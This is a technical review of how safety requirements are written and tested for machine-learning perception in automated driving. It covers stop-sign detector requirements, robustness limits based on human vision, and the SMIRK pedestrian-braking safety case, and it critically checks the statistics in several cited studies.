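A tester could instead start from clear conditions and change one feature at a time, which requires 16 tests including the clear one. Paterson and colleagues describe varying each feature within its expected bounds, which best fits this one-at-a-time approach. But the approach misses failures that occur only when features change together. For example, a detector may recognize a half-hidden sign by day and a fully visible one in the dark, yet miss a half-hidden sign in the dark.

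The strictest reading covers all 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Experts could remove some that hardly ever occur, such as strong sun glare in thick fog, but they would need to record why. They would also have to define "medium" fog, for instance as a range of visibility in metres, or two testers could reach different verdicts on the same detector.

### How many images the strict reading needs

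SR1's 95% can be tested with a simple formula. Suppose the detector's true success rate is p. The chance that it succeeds on n independent images in a row is pⁿ. To show with confidence C that the rate is above p, a tester who sees no misses needs enough images to make that chance no greater than 1 − C:

With p and C both at 0.95, the formula gives 58.4, so the tester needs 59 images. A detector with a true rate of 95% or less has less than a 5% chance of passing all 59. Repeating the test for all 1,728 combinations takes 101,952 images.

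Even this doesn't give 95% confidence in the whole table. A detector with a true rate of exactly 95% everywhere would pass by luck in about 84 combinations. To have 95% confidence in all of them together, the tester needs 204 images for each, or about 353,000 in total. The test can also fail good detectors. One that finds 99% of signs has a 45% chance of missing at least one in 59 images. The tester can allow for one miss by using 93 images per combination instead of 59, which increases the total.

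The images must also be independent. A hundred frames from a single drive toward one sign are closer to one trial than to a hundred, so the tester needs about 102,000 separate encounters. Few teams could film that many, and simulated encounters can replace filmed ones only if simulated fog and glare affect the detector as real fog and glare do.

The formula does not apply to MLR1 because it is for independent trials that each succeed or fail, and no single image passes or fails a mean average precision of 0.90. The score depends on how the detector ranks all its boxes against one another, and on the mix of images with and without signs. The 29 flawless images needed to show a 90% success rate are therefore not the sample size needed for MLR1. A tester can instead estimate the score's uncertainty by resampling the images thousands of times and recalculating the score each time. This works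 badly for small samples. If the detector ranks everything perfectly in a set of 59 images, every resample will also score 1.0, and the uncertainty will appear to be zero.

### Tying each requirement to part of the domain

AMLAS requires engineers to write performance and robustness requirements but gives little detail on how to do so, according to *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025), a survey from the same university. Shahbeigi and Hawkins found no agreed formal definition of robustness. They also warn that high recall does not make a detector safe, since the danger of an error depends on the situation. Some researchers base the required range of conditions on human vision, so a detector must cope wherever a human driver could.

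Another proposal is to write the two kinds of requirement together. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) attaches each performance requirement to a partial operational domain (POD), a named part of the ODD. Together the PODs must cover the whole ODD. For the stop-sign detector, one POD could be "night, light rain, undamaged sign" and another "clear day, half-obscured sign", each with its own recall requirement. This removes the ambiguity in MLR2, because good results in one POD cannot compensate for poor results in another.

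Engineers find the PODs through situation coverage. They list the factors that affect the component, divide each into a few levels, and remove combinations that cannot occur. Each remaining combination is a row in a table and describes a condition in which the requirement must hold. The method is demonstrated on camera faults, which the stop-sign table omits. The 22 faults listed, including scratched lenses, loose mountings and electromagnetic interference, fall into five groups with 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 rows, or 252 in all.

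The number of rows seems manageable because the method combines faults only within each group. A scratched lens and low light are in different groups, so no row covers both. Combining faults across all the groups would give about 81 million rows. Removing impossible combinations helps little, as it cut the total within groups only from 288 to 252. The work is a position paper with illustrative expert input, and it leaves open how to choose the most important PODs.

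### A derivation that readers can check

Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) address successive bad frames in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*. Their example is a car that uses a learned model to find the lane markings and keep to the centre of its lane on a US highway at 31 m/s. The top requirement is that the probability of the car leaving its safe area must be below 10⁻⁸ per hour. From this they derive the requirement that the car's estimate of its sideways position must not be wrong by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 frames in a row. Their other figures imply 100 frames a second, so the car would travel about 44 metres in that time.

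To allow for persistent errors, they assume that the probability of an error grows by 5% with each frame. This gives a maximum initial error rate of 2.7%, or an accuracy of at least 97.3%. The published limit matches a calculation that multiplies 143 factors, starting at 0.027, with each factor 5% larger than the last. After about 75 frames the factors exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability. Capping them at 1 would relax the limit to about 24%, so the mistake makes the requirement stricter than the assumed error growth justifies.

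They then set the required accuracy at 88.9%, which allows four times as many errors as their own limit. They cite other safeguards in the car and the results of offline validation, but don't show how they arrived at 88.9% from these. Another requirement limits the mean squared error in position to 0.66 metres. But squared error is measured in square metres, so a limit of 0.66 allows a typical error of 0.81 metres, more than the 0.66 metres they intended.

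These faults matter, but readers can find them because the derivation is written out with a reason for each step. They can't check Paterson and colleagues' 95% this way.

Shahbeigi and colleagues also propose a template for requirements, with slots for the conditions, the metric and its limit, the number of successive inputs, the probability of failure and the confidence. In this form, with invented numbers, SR1 might become: "On dry roads by day, the detector shall not miss a stop sign within 80 metres for more than five frames in a row, with a failure probability below one in 50,000 signs, shown with 95% confidence."

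This is much closer to what the car needs, but it is far harder to test. By the formula for a test with no failures, the tester would need about 150,000 approaches to stop signs without a failure, all on dry roads by day. At 500 signs per 1,000 miles, that is 300,000 miles of driving. A team can reduce the amount of testing by giving the car another source of information, such as a map of stop signs, and requiring less of the detector. The team would then need evidence that the map and the detector do not fail at the same junctions.

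Choosing which conditions to leave out is also risky. Shahbeigi and colleagues suggest that ambient temperature may not matter for lane detection, and that engineers can exclude such factors if they record the decision. But the situation-coverage paper includes extreme temperature in its list of camera faults, and temperature disrupted Thompson's circuit.

### Letting failures correct the requirements

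Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, expect the first set of requirements to be wrong and use tests to correct it. In their method, a search program generates scenes in a driving simulator and looks for counterexamples, which are scenes that fit the stated assumptions about where the car will drive but in which the car breaks a requirement. Engineers group the counterexamples by cause, then change the system, refine the requirement or revise the assumptions.

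Bennaceur and colleagues tried this on a simulated car that brakes for pedestrians. Its detector consistently failed to recognise children with enough confidence to trigger the brakes. A larger version of the detector raised mean average precision from 0.47 to 0.55 but did not make the car safe, because it still braked too late at short distances. They attribute the late braking to slower processing, but the extra delay was only 1.6 milliseconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about 2 centimetres in that time, so another cause seems more likely.

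Further training on 1,000 examples of children cut collisions in the failing scenes from 100% to 0% in normal weather. Training on 50 examples made almost no difference. In a separate fix, the car began to brake gently when the detector was only 30% confident, and it hit a child in two of 25 runs instead of all 25.

The evidence is weak. After the extra training, the car braked successfully in every fog test, but the original fog experiment had only five runs for each type of pedestrian. If the retest also had five runs per type, five successes would show with 95% confidence only that the success rate for that type was above 55%. The extra images also came from the simulator used for the tests, so the results are little evidence of how the car would respond to real children in real fog. Bennaceur and colleagues acknowledge the simulator's limits, and they did not design the study to show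 that their method beats ordinary requirements work.

Revising the assumptions is the repair that is easiest to misuse. If the stop-sign detector fails on half-obscured signs, its developers could collect more examples or make the car approach junctions more slowly. They could also delete "50%" from the table, which would let the detector pass without making it any safer. Deleting it is defensible only if the car can avoid such signs or detect when it has encountered one, and a detector that misses a sign entirely cannot report that the sign was half hidden.

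### Whether practitioners write such requirements

Vogelsang and Borg (2019) interviewed four data scientists for an early study, *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*. One considered predictive power a functional requirement and said that a project must specify its evaluation metric, but that customers don't understand the metrics. Another pointed out that if 10% of the records in a dataset contain errors, a program that never reports an error is 90% accurate. Four interviews can't establish how common these views are, but a customer who would accept that program would probably accept MLR1 without asking what it hides.

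For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues interviewed 19 people at five companies and found no single practice for deriving requirements. One participant described starting from a limit of one collision in a billion hours and dividing that risk among the parts of the system, much as in stage one of AMLAS. Another thought it would be impossible to capture an autonomous vehicle's behaviour this way. That participant's team would start with rough requirements and learn the rest through testing, as Bennaceur and colleagues later proposed.

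Participants had the most trouble further down the chain, with requirements for data and labels. They could often work out roughly how accurate a function had to be, but not how precisely people had to label the training images. One asked how to categorize child pedestrians so that a team could measure whether its data covered their variety. Another described annotators who disagreed about which lane a car is in while it changes lanes. Such disagreements affect the score directly, because testers calculate IoU against boxes that people have drawn.

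*Understanding and Managing Non-functional Requirements for Machine Learning Systems* (Habibullah, 2023) combines this study with other interviews and a survey. It reports that practitioners also find qualities such as fairness and transparency hard to define and measure. Because the thesis includes the interviews with the same 19 people, its support is only partly independent.

More recent interviews suggest that written requirements also go out of date. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers in 2025. They concluded that teams retrain models and replace sensors faster than they update requirements and repeat tests, and they call the resulting backlog requirements debt. Both this study and the one by Habibullah and colleagues relied on interviews and recruited largely from the Swedish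 car industry, so neither can show what share of companies write requirements like MLR2.

Switching the stop-sign detector to a camera with half the resolution in each dimension would create such a debt. A sign 80 metres away would cover a quarter as many pixels, so the old test results would no longer support SR1, even though its wording had not changed.

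## Image recognition: setting robustness limits by human vision

The stop-sign table covers signs that are 10% and 50% hidden, but another team might have chosen 20% and 70%. If the limits in a robustness requirement are arbitrary, a pass shows only that the model met an arbitrary test. For image recognition, developers usually take their limits from a mathematical bound on pixel values, a public benchmark or the judgement of experts. Researchers at Toronto, Waterloo and other universities proposed setting the limits by measuring how much an image can change before people stop recognising what is in it.

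### What the usual limits can justify

A bounded pixel change is the most precise kind of limit. Write x for the original image, x′ for the altered one and f for the model. The requirement is then:

f(x′) = f(x) whenever |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

Le and Cao tested their digit networks against a limit of this kind. A program can check the rule, but the formula does not justify the value of ε. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, brightening the whole photograph by 20 exceeds the limit, though most people would see the same scene in slightly stronger light. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) warns that testing only the worst cases within such a bound will miss some of a model's failings.

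Benchmarks such as ImageNet-C apply named corruptions to images at fixed strengths, so developers can compare models on identical images. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) introduced ImageNet-C with 15 corruptions, plus four spare ones for further experiments. Each corruption has five strengths, and many imitate a physical cause, such as a fast-moving camera or bit errors in the image data.

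These strengths are settings in an image-processing program, and one setting can affect two photographs very differently. The same increase in brightness may reveal an object in a dark photograph but wash one out in a bright photograph. *SwordBench* (2026), which reuses the ImageNet-C corruptions, leaves out the highest strength because it often hides the object. A model that fails on those images could still meet a reasonable requirement.

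Experts can tie the limits to the operational design domain (ODD), as Shahbeigi and colleagues do for camera faults. Experts know that lenses get scratched and that fog forms on certain roads, but they find it much harder to say how many scratches a model should tolerate.

### The Toronto proposal

In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (2020), Hu, Salay and colleagues suggested that a model should tolerate any change that does not alter what a person perceives. They added faint random noise to a street photograph and gave it to YOLO v4, an object detector. In the noisy version, the detector mistook a sign for a traffic light and found a car it had missed in the original.

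A formula that estimates visibility had classed the noise as invisible and would have allowed a variance of up to 0.067 in that photograph. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, this is a standard deviation of about a quarter of the range, which most viewers would surely notice. Such a formula is therefore a doubtful substitute for asking people what they can see.

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) used people's responses to set robustness limits. To choose what to test, they started from *CV-HAZOP*, a public checklist of hazards for computer vision, and kept 954 of its 1,470 entries. Of the 50 ways of altering an image that they found in two software libraries, 45 matched a hazard on the list, and 31 of those could vary continuously in strength. They then tested eight, each for a different hazard: changes to colour channels, contrast, defocus blur,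 brightness, frost, colour jitter, JPEG compression and Gaussian noise.

### Two requirements and a measure of visual change

The method has two classes of requirement. Correctness preservation requires the model to be at least as accurate on altered images as on the originals. Prediction preservation requires the model's answers to stay the same, whether or not they are right. The share of altered images that get the same answer as their originals must be at least as high as it is for images that have barely changed. Testers can check prediction preservation without knowing the right answers, so it also works on unlabelled images.

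Both requirements apply only up to a limit on visual change, Δv, which replaces the program's strength setting:

Δv = 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image; otherwise Δv = 1 − VIF

Visual information fidelity (VIF) uses the statistics of natural scenes to estimate how much of the original image's visual information remains. A Δv of 0.5 means that about half of that information is lost.

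The paper illustrates the two requirements with three photographs and six brightened copies. ResNet-50 correctly labels one of the three photographs and two of the six copies. Its accuracy is one third on both sets, so it preserves correctness. It does not preserve its predictions, because its prediction changes for one of the six copies but for none of the three least altered copies.

A model that is wrong about two photographs in three has therefore met a robustness requirement. A program that always answered "no car" would meet both robustness requirements, since it would lose no accuracy and never change its answer. These requirements are useful only alongside a functional requirement that sets a minimum accuracy on clear images.

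### How people set the limit

About 2,000 people took part on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a screen of visual noise, and answered whether it showed a car. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. For each of the eight transformations, Hu and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of original and altered ImageNet photographs and had five people judge each image. This gave 40,000 judgements of altered images and 40,000 of originals. The researchers also ran a smaller experiment with four transformations on CIFAR-10.

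To find the limit for one transformation, they sorted the altered images by Δv, divided them into intervals and calculated human accuracy in each. They then smoothed the results and used a statistical test to find where accuracy fell significantly below its level on the originals. They did the same for the share of unchanged answers. Five of the ImageNet results show how much the limits vary:

| Transformation | Limit for answers staying correct | Limit for answers staying the same |
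|---|---|---|
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |

People could still pick out cars when blur had removed 98% of the visual information, as measured by Δv, but they lost accuracy under colour jitter at about half that value. Δv makes different settings of one transformation comparable, but the same value does not mean the same difficulty across transformations. The contrast limits differ because answers that change from wrong to right can offset those that change from right to wrong, which keeps accuracy steady.

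The limits also depend on the images. For frost, the limit for correct answers was 0.84 on ImageNet and 0.61 on the much smaller CIFAR-10 pictures. Hu and colleagues accept that each new task and type of image needs its own experiment, but argue that a limit can be reused for new images of the same type. To support this, they drew two random subsets, each with 60% of the images, and found that the resulting curves did not differ detectably from each other or from the full results. This evidence is weak because any two such subsets share at least a third of their images and the full set contains both.

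### ResNet-50 and Gaussian noise

The limit for Gaussian noise is 0.91 for both requirements. To check ResNet-50 against it, Hu and colleagues drew 200 batches of 50 photographs and added noise of random strength, keeping Δv at or below 0.91. They then calculated the loss, which is the score on the originals (or on the barely altered images) minus the score on the noisy ones. To pass with 95% confidence, a model has to satisfy

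loss + 1.645 × standard deviation of the loss ≤ 0

| | Score to match | Score with noise | Loss | Standard deviation | Left side of the formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers correct | 99.53% | 99.08% | 0.0045 | 0.0061 | 0.0145 | Fail |
| Answers unchanged | 99.60% | 99.49% | 0.0011 | 0.0045 | 0.0085 | Fail |

None of the 13 models in the study passed with 95% confidence. Hu and colleagues say this is unsurprising, because developers had not trained the models on the full range of changes that people tolerate. Another likely reason is that the test allows no loss of accuracy, so a model that is exactly as accurate on noisy photographs as on clear ones would pass only about 5% of the time. With the standard deviation in the table, ResNet-50 would have needed to be right on 100.5% of the noisy photographs to pass.

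The comparison also holds models to a stricter standard than people. The human range extends until there is evidence of a significant drop, while a model passes only if there is evidence that it has had no drop. A smaller human experiment would detect fewer drops, which would tend to raise the limit and make the requirement harder for the model to meet.

Stating a tolerated loss would solve the first problem. ResNet-50 would pass on correctness with an allowance of 2 percentage points, because its loss is below 1.45 points with 95% confidence, but it would fail with an allowance of 1 point. *Arguing Reliability of Machine Learning-based Components* (2025), by several of the same researchers, takes a step towards stating a tolerance. It proposes AMLAS-r, an extension of the AMLAS process used for the stop-sign detector, and calls for performance to remain "reasonably unaffected" by changes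 such as frost or dimmer light, though "reasonably" still needs a numerical limit.

### What the benchmarks had missed

The clearest gap Hu and colleagues found was in JPEG compression on CIFAR-10. Seven models scored between 97.3% and 99.1% on the benchmark's compressed images, but between 93.6% and 97.0% over the range of compression that people tolerated. The benchmark covered only part of that range, so it made all seven look more robust than they were. The top model on the benchmark came fifth when the researchers ranked the models by loss of accuracy.

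In another reported gap, one model ranked second for correctness under compression but last for keeping its answers the same. Its figures contradict each other. A model that correctly classifies 99.4% of the originals and 96.6% of the compressed copies must give the same yes-or-no answer for at least 96.0% of the pairs, but the paper gives 93.7%. Two rows of results may have been swapped.

The differences between the ImageNet models are too small to rank them. Under Gaussian noise, the six models' losses on prediction preservation ranged from −0.0002 to 0.0011, while the standard deviation for ResNet-50 alone was 0.0045.

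*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, gives better evidence about the ImageNet-C benchmark. The study tested 14 corruptions with 7,718 participants, who chose between 16 categories instead of answering yes or no. It divided the Δv scale from 0 to 1 into 40 intervals and counted those with at least 20 ImageNet-C images. The share of intervals that met this threshold ranged from 33% for motion blur to 59% for brightness. For Gaussian noise, the benchmark had almost no images with a Δv below 0.5, and two models with nearly the same benchmark score had different average accuracy over the whole scale.

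### Whether people are the right standard

A robustness limit based on human vision is too lenient for a model that can recognize more than people can. *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017) found that people classified blurred and noisy images more accurately than neural networks did, which made human vision look like a demanding target. But *LAION-C* (2025) reports that the best models now match or outperform people on a set of new synthetic distortions, and typically do better than people when something covers the object or changes its brightness.

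A requirement based on human vision may also be too weak for safety. A driver blinded by low sun cannot see a stop sign, so the requirement would allow a detector to miss it too, even though the car still has to stop. The engineers would have to start from the hazard, as AMLAS does.

In 2020, Hu and colleagues proposed human performance as a baseline for part of the minimum expected behaviour. A model that meets the baseline may still have to do more. The baseline is still useful for models that beat people on average, because they can make different mistakes. Liu et al. (2025), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, found consistent differences from human perception even in models with higher overall accuracy. Testing within the range that people can handle can catch errors that hardly any person would make.

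Shen and colleagues separately measure the share of human performance that a model matches across the whole scale of visual change (Δv) and how far the model exceeds people where it does better. Under Gaussian noise, three of 21 models were more accurate than people once Δv passed 0.85, but none of the 21 matched human accuracy across the whole scale. The largest gaps were for blur. These findings do not contradict the *LAION-C* result, since the two studies used different distortions.

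Some researchers would judge image quality by how well machines can use the image. *Image Quality Assessment for Machines* (2025) treats input quality as a separate question from model robustness. A car could use such a measure to detect that its camera image is too poor to trust. The measure would be a bad source of robustness requirements, though, because it would set the limit at whatever the model could already handle.

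The 2022 paper acknowledges that its correctness requirement may seem too hard for machines, and suggests that training on the full range of image changes that humans can handle might help. Shen and colleagues later tried this on two models with about 12,000 images. Under glass blur, which imitates frosted glass, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 57% to 77% of human accuracy. They trained and tested on the same kinds of corruption, so this is little evidence that the model would handle other kinds better.

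### Moving vehicles and combined faults

A 200-millisecond glimpse allows a fair comparison with a network that processes each image in one pass, but it is a poor model of driving. A driver approaching a stop sign from 80 metres away at 100 km/h has almost three seconds to look at it, and can probably recognise it through worse frost than a participant could in one glimpse. The experimental limit may therefore be too lenient for a detector that replaces the driver.

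*Trustworthy Visual Predicates for Robust Manipulation Understanding under Degradation* (2026) points out that degradation in video can disrupt continuity over time as well as the appearance of each frame. When Hu and colleagues shortened the hazard checklist, they removed every entry that dealt with time, because altering a single image cannot reproduce those hazards. A vehicle developer would have to restore those entries and show video to human participants.

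The experiments also do not cover combined faults, such as frost on a dim evening. In *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness* (2023), the networks' accuracy fell as more corruptions were combined in an image, and with five or six it was rarely better than guessing. Δv can be calculated for a combination, but it is not obvious which limit to apply, because the limits for correct answers under single transformations range from 0.48 to 0.98. Testing all 28 pairs of the eight transformations, at 5,000 judgements a pair, would take 140,000 judgements of altered images.

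Shen and colleagues found a way to set the limits with fewer human experiments. Human accuracy fell in much the same way under four kinds of noise, and likewise under five kinds of blur, so one experiment could set the limit for each group. The models still need to be tested on each kind of noise and blur separately, because heavy Gaussian noise harmed them more than heavy uniform noise did, while people showed no such difference.

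Δv suits only changes such as noise, blur and lighting. It does not apply to a rotated sign, and the 2020 paper left open the question of shadows across part of an object. Experts therefore still have to use their judgement to set the limit for a stop sign half hidden by a branch.

The original experiments also tested only whether a picture contained a car, but a vehicle must locate the car too. *DecompoVision* (Hu, Marsso and colleagues, 2023) extends the method by splitting object detection into locating an object and then classifying it, with a requirement for each. Two person detectors had the same average precision, 0.39, but met these requirements to different degrees. On a scale from 0 to 1, one scored 0.77 for locating and 0.84 for classifying, while the other scored 0.81 and 0.73. A model that meets both requirements also meets the requirement for detection as a whole, but a model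 can meet that overall requirement and still fail one of the two.

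## SMIRK: a pedestrian braking system taken through the whole process

The stop-sign example covers only the first two of AMLAS's six stages. SMIRK, a program that brakes a simulated car for pedestrians, provides an example of the other four. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published its safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), along with the code, images and test reports. They believe it is the first complete, open safety case for a learned component in a driver-assistance system.

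SMIRK runs only in a commercial driving simulator, ESI Pro-SiVIC. *SMIRK*, the project page from the Research Institutes of Sweden (RISE), prohibits using the program in a real vehicle. The project also assumes, without checking, that everything around the learned part complies with ISO 26262, the established standard for malfunctions in road vehicles, so the safety case covers only the risks that machine learning adds.

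### From radar to brake

A human driver steers the car and can brake at any time. When the radar finds an object ahead, SMIRK calculates the time to collision. If this is under four seconds, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to a pedestrian detector, a neural network from the YOLOv5 family with about 7.5 million parameters. If the network finds a pedestrian, a "safety cage" checks whether the image resembles the training data and applies a few common-sense rules, for example that pedestrians do not fly. If the cage accepts the image, the car brakes at full power.

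The cage receives only images in which the network has already detected a pedestrian. It can cancel braking but cannot start it, so it does not protect pedestrians the network fails to detect.

A workshop at the start of the project identified two hazards: missing a pedestrian, and braking for something that isn't one ("ghost braking"). Missing a pedestrian has more severe consequences, but the driver can still brake, whereas the driver has no chance to counteract ghost braking.

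The team kept the operational design domain (ODD) as small as it could: a single-lane country road in clear daylight, no other traffic, a top speed of 70 km/h, and at most one upright pedestrian, moving in a straight line at under 15 km/h. Within it, the car must brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The detailed requirements are:

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Detection | 93% accuracy for pedestrians within 80 m |
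| Misses | At most 7% within 50 m |
| False detections | At most 0.1 per 100 images within 80 m |
| Repeated misses | In 99% of sequences of five images, no pedestrian within 80 m is missed in more than one image |
| Position | Within 50 cm of the true position |
| Speed | At least 10 images a second |
| Robustness, within 50 m | Performs as required in every situation in the ODD, whatever the pedestrian's upright pose, size or appearance |

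Most of these come from *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study of a car approaching a crossing. The 93% comes from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues checked that SMIRK could reach it and that the car then behaved well in simulation. This shows that the figure is achievable, but it is weaker support than deriving the figure from the hazard.

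The 80 metres does fit the rest of the design, since a car at 70 km/h covers 78 metres in four seconds. But if the pedestrian is running towards the car, the four-second alarm can come at 94 metres, where none of the numerical requirements applies.

### Inspections and simulated people

Reviewers from the partner organisations formally inspected the system requirements and the data specification. In each inspection, the reviewers first read the document alone, each from an assigned perspective. They then met to compare findings, and later checked the authors' corrections. The overlap between reviewers' findings helped the team estimate how much work remained, because reviewers who keep finding the same faults have probably found most of them. The team added the requirements on the pedestrian's size and appearance as a result of the first inspection.

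The data specification contains 20 requirements for the data to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. It replaces the "sufficient range" of distances that Gauerhof and colleagues had asked for with every distance from 10 to 100 metres, which a tester can check. Another requirement is that each hand-off box around a pedestrian be at most 10% larger than the smallest box that would fit.

Scripts produced the images by moving eight human figures through 616 scenarios each, varying their speed, direction and position. The scripts also moved five plain shapes, which represented objects that should not trigger the brakes, through 20 scenarios each. They did not vary sensor faults, although one of the 20 requirements is to include examples of known system failures.

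The team then divided the figures and shapes among three sets:

| Set | Use | Figures | Shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Training, and choosing settings | Man in casual clothes, woman in business-casual clothes, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | The developers' own test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business-casual clothes | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Independent test before release | Woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

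This is a stricter test than a random split, which would have put almost identical video frames in all three sets. Engineers from Infotiv, a company with no part in building the model, led the verification. The National Academies recommend separating the two teams in this way. They also advise the verification team to collect its own data, but SMIRK did not do this, since all three sets came from the same simulated scenarios.

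Borg and colleagues checked for balance by comparing the shares of women (37.5%) and children (12.5%) in the whole collection with Swedish accident statistics. But the network learned from only two men, one woman and no children, so the balance of the whole collection is little evidence that the training data was balanced.

### A missed requirement

After training, the developers set the network's confidence cut-off at 0.448, which gave 0.1 false detections per 100 images on the validation data. On the internal test data the rate was 0.42, over four times the limit. The only geometric shape in the development data was a cylinder, and the network too often mistook spheres and cones for people.

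The team neither retrained the network nor relaxed the requirement. It relied on the safety cage, which it had planned from the start, and judged the two together. On the verification data they scored:

| Measure | Limit | Network alone | Network with cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
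| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The cage rejected every shape. The 23 remaining false detections were badly placed boxes around real pedestrians, for whom braking would have been right. The system easily met the position and speed requirements: its largest position error was 12.8 cm, and the slowest image took 52 milliseconds to process.

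The detection figures understate the network's performance because the total includes images with no pedestrian. The network detected pedestrians in 99.9% of the images that contained one on its own, and in 98.0% with the cage.

The last row of the table shows that SMIRK, with the cage switched on, passes the test but fails the requirement. The requirement allows repeated misses in 1% of sequences, but the test allowed 3%, and Borg and colleagues do not explain the change. Neither the formal inspection nor the independent verification caught this.

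### How the cage rejects an image

The cage's check for unfamiliar images is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image and then rebuild it. SMIRK's autoencoder squeezes roughly 30,000 values into 1,024. It trained on the development images, so it should rebuild similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. Write xᵢ for the values in the image, x′ᵢ for the rebuilt ones and n for their number. The cage rejects the image if

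(1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² > 0.004

A lower threshold would reject more shapes but also more people, and a higher one would reject fewer of both. The developers chose 0.004 so that the number of rejected validation images roughly matched the number of unfamiliar images in the validation set. The choice therefore depended on how well the autoencoder separated cylinders from three adults.

Early versions fed the whole camera image to the autoencoder. This was promising for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but a cube on the road took up too little of the image to stand out. The developers switched to a crop around the detected object, stretched to a standard shape. This made the cage better at rejecting objects, but a crop contains much less evidence that the car has left its ODD.

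The autoencoder was also unreliable at close range, where the developers had few training images, so they turned it off for objects less than 10 metres away. They also made every rejection permanent, because the ODD contains only one object at a time. If the cage rejects a pedestrian once, SMIRK will not brake for that person in any later image.

### The construction worker

The published counts of missed pedestrians, divided into slices of the verification data, show the price of the cage:

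| Slice | Misses, network alone | Misses with cage |
|---|---|---|
| All pedestrians within 50 m | 165 | 2,927 |
| Pedestrians partly out of view | 165 | 226 |
| Woman | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |

On its own, the network missed almost nobody at close range except people at the edge of the image. Nearly all its difficulty with children occurred beyond 80 metres, where a child covers only a few pixels. Borg and colleagues called children the most troublesome slice of the data, but confirmed that SMIRK met its requirements for them, with 0.81% missed within 50 metres.

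With the cage on, SMIRK performs worst at close range on the construction worker. The cage added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were of him. He appears in about a third of the close images, or some 30,700, so the cage alone made SMIRK miss him in about 8% of them. That is over the 7% limit, even though the average miss rate is 3.2%, and it breaks the requirement to recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance.

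The autoencoder probably rejected the image because his work clothes look unlike anything the three adults in the development data wore. If so, it worked as designed by rejecting an unfamiliar image, even though the network had correctly recognised a person in it.

In exchange, the cage removed 307 false detections. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the verification data has about 33 times as many images with pedestrians as without. The trade-off would be hard to justify in a car with no driver, but it is easier to defend when a driver can brake for a missed pedestrian and can't prevent ghost braking.

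The developers could change the model by adding people in work clothes to the training data, though they would then need new figures for verification. They could change the safeguard by raising the threshold or dropping the rule that a rejection is permanent. Excluding construction workers from the ODD would make the figures pass too, but road workers are among the people a car is most likely to meet on a country road.

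### Tests of the whole system

In stage six, the team tested the complete system in the simulated car. The test conditions (starting side, distance, figure, walking speed, walking direction and car speed) have 2,430 combinations. A program picked 25 that were supposed to include every pair of values from any two conditions, but the six figures and five walking directions alone make 30 pairs. The 25 tests include only 21 of those 30. Neither the child nor the construction worker walks straight towards the car in any test.

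SMIRK started to brake at the first possible moment in all 25 tests and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the collisions, the pedestrian began 15 metres away and the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 m/s before it hit her. In the other, a woman 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, which hit her at 15.99 m/s. She was about a second away at the start, long enough for full braking to slow the car by far more than 0.01 m/s, and the paper doesn't explain why it slowed so little. Both tests count as passes because the requirement is to brake, not to avoid a collision.

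The team repeated these tests with random changes of up to 10% in the numerical values, and SMIRK braked for the pedestrian every time. It never braked in the 13 tests with shapes or in their repeats. By the formula for a test with no failures, 50 independent successes with pedestrians would show with 95% confidence only that SMIRK brakes in more than 94% of cases. The repeats are too similar to the originals to count as independent, so the evidence is weaker than that. The car was also travelling at under 22 km/h in 13 of the 25 original pedestrian tests.

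SMIRK braked in all eight tests that used the construction worker, but this is weak evidence that it would do so reliably. If the cage rejected him in 8% of approaches, eight independent tests would still all succeed about half the time.

### What a detector of unfamiliar inputs can cover

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews such detectors and explains why "unfamiliar" covers several problems. Its example is a car for the European market that reads traffic signs. A Chinese sign lies outside the car's ODD. A rare European sign lies inside the ODD, but the training data may contain too few examples for the model to learn it. The model may also fail to learn a sign that is in the training data, because the developers chose the settings that gave the best overall score.

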